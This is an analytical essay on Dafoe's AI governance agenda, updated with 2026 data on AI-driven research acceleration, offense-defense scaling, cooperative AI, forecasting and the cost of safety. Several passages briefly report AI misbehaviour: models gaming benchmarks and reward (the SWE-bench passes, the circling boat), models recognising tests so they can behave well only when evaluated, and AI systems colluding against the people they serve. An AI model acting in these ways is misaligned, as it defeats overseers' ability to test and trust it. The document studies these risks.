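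The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

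Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, as would happen if a bottleneck had been removed. When scores from unreleased models are included, sustained acceleration is the better interpretation.

Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger gain for researchers, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,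 the pace of discovery varies with the square root of labor, so this speedup requires four to nine times as much labor. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold gain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

Under a strict MIN function, ten times the labor would add nothing if computing power were already the scarcer input. METR's findings therefore count against the strictest kind of bottleneck, at least for now. Readers of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed a milder bottleneck that could still appear within researchers' working days. If people spend half their time on coding and half on other work that each piece of code requires, even instant coding could at most double their output.

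Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. However, in a 29 November interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

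These statements are less contradictory than they sound. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab needs increasing research labor to keep its old pace, so the index could stay steady even if AI contributes a lot. Anthropic and DeepMind may also differ.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

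The 2026 evidence makes rapid progress considerably more plausible than the skeptics of 2018 thought, but it is weaker evidence about how broad that progress will be. METR measured mostly tasks with clear answers, and a system could improve quickly at those but slowly at diplomacy or management. One doubling of speed also does not establish that Dafoe's parameter will stay above 1. Research on sequences is still worth doing, though it may have to cover months instead of decades.

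### When AGI is a useful concept

Arguments for broad progress often rely on artificial general intelligence, which Dafoe defines as AI that can reason broadly across domains. He distinguishes this from human-level ability, because an AGI could in principle reason less well than an adult, and a collection of narrow systems could outperform people at many tasks without general intelligence. Even a system with the general intelligence of a four-year-old might learn new domains quickly, because it would have a computer's memory, speed and access to specialized programs.

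Dafoe gives three conditions that make AGI a more strategically relevant concept:

1. It corresponds to a cluster of capabilities that come as a bundle, probably because they all follow from general reasoning.
2. It has transformative implications, such as setting off rapid general progress.
3. It arrives early in the sequence of transformative capabilities.

He considers the second condition plausible and raises doubts about the others. There might be different kinds of general reasoning, with AI vastly superhuman at some and still subhuman at others. AGI might also be much harder to build than superhuman systems for surveillance, hacking or even invention. In that case the world could change radically before AGI existed, and a government that waited for AGI would react too late.

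The AI systems of 2018 gave little support to the idea of a bundle. They could recognize faces but failed Winograd schemas, short puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Language models solved most of these within a few years, and the same general-purpose models now write code, find security flaws and assist with research. This supports the first condition, although the models' abilities remain uneven. It also makes the date of AGI's arrival less useful to policymakers, since a model can do all these things while people still disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

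### The strategic properties of AI

A government can know that a capability is coming without knowing whether to fear it, so Dafoe asks about the strategic properties of each kind of AI, meaning the features that affect how secure countries are and how easily they can cooperate. He defines some of these properties but only names others, such as "centralizing". For those, the table gives the usual meaning.

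| Property | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Offense-biased | For a given goal, attacking costs less than defending. | A cheap drone that only an expensive missile can stop |
| Destruction-biased | Destroying value is easy, though capturing it may be hard. | An engineered virus that kills people but wins no territory |
| First-mover advantage | Whoever attacks first, or develops a capability first, gains from doing so. | A cyberattack that disables the enemy's ability to reply |
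| Centralizing | Power moves into fewer hands. | A system that only two or three companies can afford to train |
| Dual use | Outsiders can't easily distinguish dangerous or military development from safe or economic development. | A program that finds software flaws for repair or for attack |
| Wisdom-enhancing | People make better judgments with its help. | An adviser that warns a leader about a misread threat |

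The most extreme case is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. First-mover advantages and technology that favors offense over defense make it more likely. Dafoe also asks whether AI will be transparent, whether it will stabilize crises, and whether it will favor authoritarian or democratic governments. Some of these properties depend on developers' choices. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters, since the world has better prospects if AI can give wise advice before it makes a decisive cyber first strike possible.

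In 2018, opinions on whether AI would favor offense or defense were mostly conjecture. Dafoe cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who guessed that AI would favor defense in cyberspace. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, believed that specialized defensive systems would beat general AI. Dafoe replies that, by the same logic, specialized offensive systems should also beat general AI.

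He also writes that defense-biased technology broadly makes a world of several powers more stable. A later paper on GovAI's website, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, complicates this. In its model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, a high defensive advantage is best for both. But an intermediate balance is worse than a high offensive advantage, because states then have to arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that do occur are large. A small shift toward defense could therefore leave both states worse off.

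Other writers doubt that the balance changes much, pointing to the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. That seems right, since countries facing a dangerous weapon may avoid fighting or spend heavily on protection.

The agenda's mapping task also covers technologies other than AI, such as synthetic biology, quantum computing and undersea sensors, if they could matter before transformative AI arrives or affect the route to it. Dafoe's slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list Garfinkel's work on the political implications of cryptography under this heading, along with a project by Garfinkel and Dafoe on AI's strategic properties.

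### How offense and defense change with investment

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) gave the cohort's most precise answer to these questions in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, which examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. The balance can change as spending rises, although political scientists had often described it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defense that costs $1 million, a fixed ratio of 3:1 implies that $6 million will defeat a $2 million defense. But if $1 million pays for a wall along only half the border, the attacker can walk around it until the defender spends the second $1 million to close the gap.

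Their model of software flaws works the same way. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, up to N. The two sides search independently, and no new flaws appear in the meantime. If the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, neither more than N, the expected number of zero days is:

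A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and the fraction (N − D)/N is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

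When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first because the two tend to find different flaws. After the halfway point, the defender benefits because it has fewer flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also calculate how much the attacker must invest to expect one zero day. An investment of 2 is enough against a defender who invests 5, but against a defender who invests 9, the attacker has to invest 10 and find every flaw.

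Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps and a large one can hold the whole front. They expected it wherever a small defense leaves gaps an attacker can exploit but a large enough one covers every route and stops the attack on each, though it could also arise in other ways. In missile defense, full coverage is probably out of reach. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, about five missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and about fifty get through when a hundred face a hundred. For full coverage, defenders would have to fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought full coverage was more plausible for drone swarms, but far from certain.

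This analysis is relevant to AI because AI lets both attackers and defenders search for flaws much more intensively at little expense. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect ambiguous. More searching favors attackers at first, but different automated tools may find the same flaws, which favors defenders. They thought defenders would clearly gain in the long run if their tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

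The search for software vulnerabilities has grown much larger. More than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled.

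Repair is the weak point, because the model counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but somebody still has to write a patch and users have to install it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Other software maintainers have far fewer people. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That repair rate of about 4% will rise as maintainers get to the recent reports.

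If defenders repair only a fraction *r* of the flaws they find, the formula for the expected number of flaws open to the attacker, both zero-day and unrepaired, becomes A × (N − *r*D) / N. When both sides find all ten flaws, that number is zero at *r* = 1, five at *r* = 0.5, and 9.6 at *r* = 0.04. If *r* is one half or less, equal increases in searching by both sides never reduce it. Funding maintainers may therefore improve security more in 2026 than funding better search tools.

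### AI that helps people cooperate

Some of the agenda's strategic questions are about how AI could help parties cooperate. Dafoe asks whether AI could advise the parties to a dispute, mediate between them, find mutually beneficial deals between strangers, or monitor compliance with agreements. He is especially interested in binding commitments built into contracts that an AI system adjudicates, because great powers have no strong court above them to enforce their promises.

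Dafoe took up these questions with Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach and other colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They observed that many of AI's famous successes had come in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In most of life, people's interests partly conflict and partly overlap, as when drivers share a road or countries negotiate over trade, and everyone involved can do better by cooperating. They proposed a research field on building machines that can cooperate and tools that help people do so.

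It divides the necessary abilities into four groups. *Understanding* means predicting how others will act, what they want, and what they believe about one's own intentions. *Communication* means sharing information, which is harder when the other side has a reason to lie. *Commitment* means making promises and threats credible. *Institutions* are the norms, rules and organizations that make cooperation worthwhile, from informal conventions to a central authority.

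Commitment is the most relevant to the risks of racing that the agenda describes. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both hold back a dangerous technology and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. If each could bind itself to hold back if and only if the other does, neither could get 4 by racing alone, and both would prefer holding back for 3 to racing for 1. Software could in principle implement such conditional commitments, as long as each country can check that the other's software really controls what the other country does. This is difficult to check for a simple contract and much harder for a national AI program.

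The paper also covers how better cooperation can do harm. Companies that cooperate to raise prices hurt their customers, and a group can cooperate against outsiders. Skills that support cooperation can also support coercion. A machine that understands people well can deceive them, and one that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Cooperative ability is therefore dual use, and less clearly good than the agenda's questions suggested.

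The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity set up in 2021, now funds research in the field. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion among AI systems as a danger, alongside conflict and failures of coordination. Developers who want their systems to cooperate also have to prevent them from colluding against the people they serve.

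## Measuring and forecasting AI progress

Governments that want to prepare for a new capability need a rough idea of when it will arrive. Dafoe next asks researchers to estimate this quantitatively by measuring the inputs and outputs of AI research, modeling how the inputs produce progress, and forecasting with both the models and expert judgment. He describes the practice of 2018 as much looser. Experts occasionally made predictions, nobody measured how accurate these were, and the experts perhaps changed their minds informally.

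### Measuring inputs and performance

Dafoe thinks the key inputs are computing power (usually called compute), talent, data, insight and money. Money buys most of the others, so adding up all five risks double counting. He wanted figures for what each strategically important company and country has, and how fast that is changing. China was his main example of an important country that outsiders understood poorly. Jeffrey Ding's report on China, which GovAI lists among its main work of 2018, made a start on this measurement with an index for comparing countries' AI potential.

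Compute has the best records. Dafoe cites data from Ray Kurzweil and William Nordhaus in which computing performance for a given cost grows exponentially from 1900 or 1940 onward, well before Moore's Law. AI Impacts found that this growth had slowed, with the computing speed a dollar could buy recently doubling every three to five years, compared with every 1.2 years over the longer run. But Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had just reported that the compute used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for five years.

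Together, these two trends imply that the faster trend could not last. Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies compute by almost 11 each year. If a dollar buys only a fifth more compute each year, spending on the largest training runs has to grow about ninefold annually. Developers can also train for longer or use their chips more efficiently, but only up to a point. A company that began with a $1 million training run would spend about $60 billion on a run five years later and more than $40 trillion after eight years, which exceeds the annual output of the United States.

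Growth in training compute did slow. In 2024 Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, or doubling every five or six months. Over eight years, growth at the 2018 rate would yield roughly a thousand times more compute than growth at this slower rate. Dafoe had warned in a footnote that extending a trend works best when the forces behind it stay the same, and when researchers can translate the input into outcomes that matter.

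Insight is harder to count, and researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance as before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of this. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency grows about threefold a year, and Amodei put the growth at about fourfold. The agreement is encouraging, though Amodei's figure is a guess.

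Better data may explain some of the progress attributed to insight. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the other estimates, perhaps because the experiments were small. The result also may not hold inside the leading companies, because the experiments used only public designs and datasets.

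To measure performance in 2018, Dafoe could cite a list of benchmark results kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Researchers now have better tools, such as an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The best score on the index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers have not trained for recently.

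Scores for the whole industry can hide differences between companies, which is why Dafoe wanted separate figures. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives an example in a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. The best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their earlier rate until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could therefore be a later instance of the same one-time gain from training models to reason. METR attributed most of it to AI's help with research, and the public scores are consistent with either explanation.

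### The AI production function

Economists call the relation between inputs and output a "production function", and Dafoe wanted researchers to estimate one for AI. He asked how far performance rises with compute, data and training time, how quickly an organization can buy these things, and how easily a newcomer can enter the field or leapfrog the leaders. The answers affect which countries could catch up. A rich government that starts late can still catch up by buying compute if progress depends mainly on that, but it needs the right people if progress depends on insight.

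A simple forecast multiplies compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The forecast then relates effective compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 10%, three such increases take it from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73. Each drop is smaller than the last, so steady growth in the inputs produces a slowing decline in loss.

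The multiplication assumes that an improved algorithm gives the same gain at every scale, but the gains from many algorithms vary with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might save only 10% of the effort in a small training run but make a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. Estimating the production function from small experiments would undervalue that design, while measuring it at the frontier would credit the algorithm with a gain that also required a great deal of compute.

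AI researchers disagree about which inputs to progress matter most. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them how progress over the past decade would have changed with only half as much of each of five inputs. On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or less algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. But they considered all five important, and the differences were modest. Suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misread the question.

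As a more practical test, Dafoe also proposed building a model that predicts how long AI will take to become superhuman at a task, given its earlier performance and the trends in inputs. If the model worked, researchers would have a forecasting tool, and if it failed, they would have "hard evidence of our ignorance".

METR's work on time horizons comes close to this, although it extends a trend in performance and leaves out the inputs. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, newer data on models from 2024 and 2025 shortened this to about 3.5 months. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the old trend implies a horizon of 3.3 hours a year later, and the new trend implies almost 11 hours. METR's original report mentioned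 a possible speedup in 2024 but had only six data points for it. Anyone who relied on the main estimate would have expected too little growth, the opposite of the error from extending the 2018 compute trend.

Some forecasters have built full models. *Notes*, METR's list of informal research, includes a model by Thomas Kwa with only eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Because the model is so simple, critics can change one assumption and see how much the predicted date shifts.

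### Six tests for a good forecasting target

Dafoe devotes his only appendix to the choice of what to forecast. It sets out six properties that a good target should have.

1. It is *relevant*, because it indicates an important economic, military or technical achievement, such as a capability that threatens the jobs of a large group of people.
2. It is *accurate*, meaning that AI reaches the target if the important event has happened or is near, and does not reach it otherwise.
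3. It is *well specified*, so that judges will not later have to ask what the question meant. The psychologist Philip Tetlock checks for this by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future, and asking whether the clairvoyant could answer without requesting clarification.
4. It is *somewhat probable in the near term*, since people learn little from watching very unlikely things fail to happen.
5. It is "epistemically temporally fractal", which means that people who forecast it well in the short run are also likely to be good at long-run forecasts. This is more plausible when the same causes will still be at work later.
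6. It is *informative in combination with the other targets*, so a set of questions should not keep asking about the same thing.

Accuracy is hard to achieve because important events are usually rare. Suppose an indicator is right 90% of the time, whether or not the event is near, and the event has a 10% chance of being near. In 100 such situations, the event is near in 10, and the indicator correctly signals 9 of them. In the other 90, it gives 9 false alarms. A positive signal therefore means only a 50% chance that the event is near. A negative signal is much more reliable, since it leaves a chance of only about 1.2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the chance that a positive signal is correct to 91%.

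A benchmark can give false alarms when AI systems find a way to pass it without the skill it is supposed to measure. METR's *Notes* give an example from March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed, so forecasters could not treat a pass as proof of useful work.

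Information theory gives a precise version of the fourth test. The information that a yes-or-no question is expected to provide, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is yes. A question at 50% provides 1 bit of information on average and a question at 1% provides about 0.08, so it takes about twelve separate 1% questions to match one at 50%. But if a 1% event does happen, it provides 6.6 bits. Dafoe makes this point in a footnote and adds that an event everyone else considers unlikely can be a worthwhile target for someone who thinks it has a fair chance.

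The same arithmetic explains the sixth test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model will score above 80% on some exam this year, and a 25% chance that it will score above 90%. If these two questions were independent, their answers would provide 1.81 bits of information in total. But a model that scores above 90% has also scored above 80%, so the answers provide only 1.5 bits.

These tests conflict. The most relevant events, such as AI that can do all human work, tend to be far off and hard to define, while the questions that judges can settle soon are often trivial. Dafoe's fifth property is supposed to connect the two, but finding out whether a given target has it takes years of scored forecasts.

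### The expert surveys

The first cohort's best-known forecasting work began before the agenda. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which Dafoe and Baobao Zhang co-wrote, reports a survey of researchers conducted in May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, they kept the survey to 12 minutes, offered payment and did not mention the topic in the invitation. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, but they may have differed in their interest in the future of AI, which nobody measured.

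The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used a looser definition, in which a machine only had to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching that level around 2040 to 2050.

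Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

The answers depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, instead of 45. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. These respondents had first considered several specific jobs, which may have made them more cautious, and some may have been thinking of when employers would actually replace their workers.

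Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given a probability and asked for the year, or given a year and asked for the probability. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in the 2023 round Grace and colleagues found that respondents put even odds 17 years away when given a probability and 34 years away when given a year. The researchers averaged the two versions because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

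Forecasts also varied with where respondents had been undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Citations and seniority made no clear difference. By 2023, the gap between Asia and everywhere else was 11 years.

The agenda relies on this survey on its first page of argument. Dafoe writes that experts see about a 10% chance of AI capabilities emerging in the next decade that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power, and about a 25% chance in the next two decades. But he explains in a footnote that these figures are for AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. That is a much higher bar, since narrower systems could transform power first. The survey didn't ask about transformative capabilities short of that, but consistent experts would have given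 the arrival of any transformative AI at least the same probability, and probably a much higher one, since AI that could do everything would surely also be able to transform wealth and power.

The mismatch makes Dafoe's case for urgency look weaker than it is. He warns in the footnote that the respondents are not forecasting experts and that nobody has shown them to be well calibrated (events they call 10% likely should happen about 10% of the time). He adds that more careful approaches gave a similar timeline, but this is only his informal impression.

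### How the forecasts changed and what happened

Researchers have repeated the survey three times. GovAI's Zhang led the 2019 round, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That round used a slightly looser definition, which included machines able to do "almost every" task. The table gives the years in which each round's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Year of survey | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
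|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample made little difference.

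Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Respondents in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds gave dates for the same 32 milestones. On average the dates moved one year closer, though eleven moved further away. The 13-year shift in the long-range date would be hard to explain if respondents had worked it out from their views on particular tasks. The long-range forecast seems to reflect a general impression of how fast the field is moving, which makes it a poor basis for planning.

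The forecast dates for several milestones have now passed, and AI reached some milestones much sooner than expected. In 2016, survey respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. Their forecast of 2024 for translation was more accurate. They expected AI to drive a truck by 2027, and to write a bestselling book and perform surgery around the middle of the century.

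The largest errors were in mathematics. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. By November 2026, an OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. That result also meets another milestone, proving a theorem publishable in a top mathematics journal, which respondents had expected to take 22 years. They expected AI to be able to wire a new home sooner, in 17 years.

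Respondents were also confident that their own work would be among the last to be automated. In 2016 they expected machines to replace surgeons in 31 to 46 years, depending on the respondent's region, but to take 80 to 124 years to replace AI researchers. Asked in the 2023 survey to name an occupation that would be among the last automated, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics. AI companies have since reported that AI does a growing share of this work.

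Grace and her coauthors had anticipated doubts about expert forecasts. They cited Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but hoped AI would be easier to forecast because long-run progress in many technologies has been regular, and because averaging many people's guesses removes some of their errors. But most of the respondents apparently made the same error about mathematics, which averaging can't remove.

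### Scored predictions and the pretraining data

Dafoe wanted rival theories, or at least schools of thought, to make many comparable predictions that people could score over time. He mentions Metaculus, a website where people forecast specific events, as one place where near-term work was under way. In November 2026 OpenAI released data that could support such a contest.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of four is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss discussed above. Pachocki argues that companies should use perplexity to compare their progress and to set shared safety standards. The published figures cover only pretraining,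 the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the data for METR. All 13 models were tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Two straight lines fit the results well, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. The simple production function instead predicts a gradual slowdown, unless the inputs grow much faster.

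One explanation for the break is that AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining. LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of compute kept growing. The company then solved its problems and applied two years of human research at once in a model finished around March 2026. Larger training runs followed within months because the compute was already there. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis. That seems reasonable, since it explains why the break is so sharp and relies mostly on events that were already public.

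The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect the comparison, and that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

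A more basic problem is that loss fails Dafoe's test of accuracy. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though reasoning and other later training improved OpenAI's models enormously. It is also hard to say what a given loss means in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but shares Mowshowitz's concern that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

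Better measures of finished models are becoming harder to build. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models are improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR's *Notes* also report that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the setup looks fake.

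Current practice therefore meets only part of Dafoe's request. Researchers have far more data than in 2018, and some publish models that give explicit dates. But Cotra and colleagues found the February break after seeing the results, and much of the argument about its cause has taken place in online comments, where nobody has to give a numerical forecast. The rival explanations imply different declines in log-perplexity during 2027. If OpenAI was only catching up, the decline should fall back toward 0.022. If AI is now speeding up pretraining research, it should stay near 0.156 or increase. Both sides could state their probabilities now, and OpenAI could settle the question by continuing to publish its results on the same sample of code.

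## Estimating what safety costs and how a race changes it

Developers can also use a forecast of when a capability will arrive to estimate how long they have to make it safe. Whether that is enough time depends on how much work safety takes, which is why Dafoe includes a chapter on AI safety in a governance agenda. Ordinary regulation and commercial caution may be enough if safety takes little work, but the world may need much more drastic institutions if it takes a lot and companies or countries gain a great deal by finishing first.

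Dafoe distinguishes accidents that happen because a system is "too dumb" from those that happen because it is "too clever". In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades and American markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars. Automatic safeguards stopped the crash before people could. More capable systems should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they are also better at finding solutions that nobody intended. For example, an AI meant to race a boat in a video game learned to earn its reward by driving in circles.

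Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but overseers may miss a subtler flaw in a system that understands how they are testing it and can behave well for the test. METR recently observed that models increasingly recognize tests, which makes this concern more practical than it was in 2018. Testing is one of the cheaper ways to make a product safe, so if it becomes less reliable as systems improve, the cost of safety will probably rise. Dafoe adds that progress in AI will also bring new opportunities for safety, which could lower the cost.

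### The safety production function

Dafoe wants researchers to estimate the *safety production function*, the relation between what developers put into safety and how safe the resulting system is. The inputs he suggests include computing power, money, talent, time for evaluation, and norms that encourage people to report risks. He also includes restrictions on the system, such as limits on its speed or generality, which directly reduce its performance. An AI that can only answer questions is easier to contain than one that can also move money, but it is less useful.

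How risk falls as safety work increases matters as well as the total work required. Suppose a new system has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, and each month of testing halves that chance. A company that tests for four months gets the risk down to 0.5%, and one that stops after three accepts 1%. Suppose instead that engineers need 24 months to find a method that works, and the risk stays at 8% until they do. A company that stops after 18 months has done three quarters of the work without reducing the risk. Dafoe also asks whether the work has to come early or late in development. Late work is harder to protect because by then the company has a finished system it could release.

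Two quantities determine how hard the governance problem is. One is the *safety-performance trade-off*, which is how much performance a developer must give up to gain some safety. The other is how strongly wealth or power responds to performance, which economists call elasticity.

The second quantity matters because it can determine whether a company adopts a safety measure. Suppose two companies each earn $50 million from competing products, and a safety measure would make one company's product 5% less capable. That company would lose $2.5 million if earnings fell in proportion to capability, but all $50 million if every customer bought the best product. If it expected the measure to save it $10 million in lawsuits, it would adopt the measure in the first market and reject it in the second, even though the engineering is the same.

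### How hard safety might be

Dafoe groups opinions about how hard safety is by the cost of safety as a share of the system's development cost. The table applies his percentages to a system that costs $1 billion to develop. He doesn't assign a policy to each group, so the last column gives the policy his reasoning seems to imply.

| Difficulty | Cost of safety | Implication for policy |
|---|---|---|
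| Easy | $10 million to $100 million (1–10%) | Spread good practice and make careless developers follow it |
| Medium | $100 million to $1 billion (10–100%) | Depends on developers' incentives |
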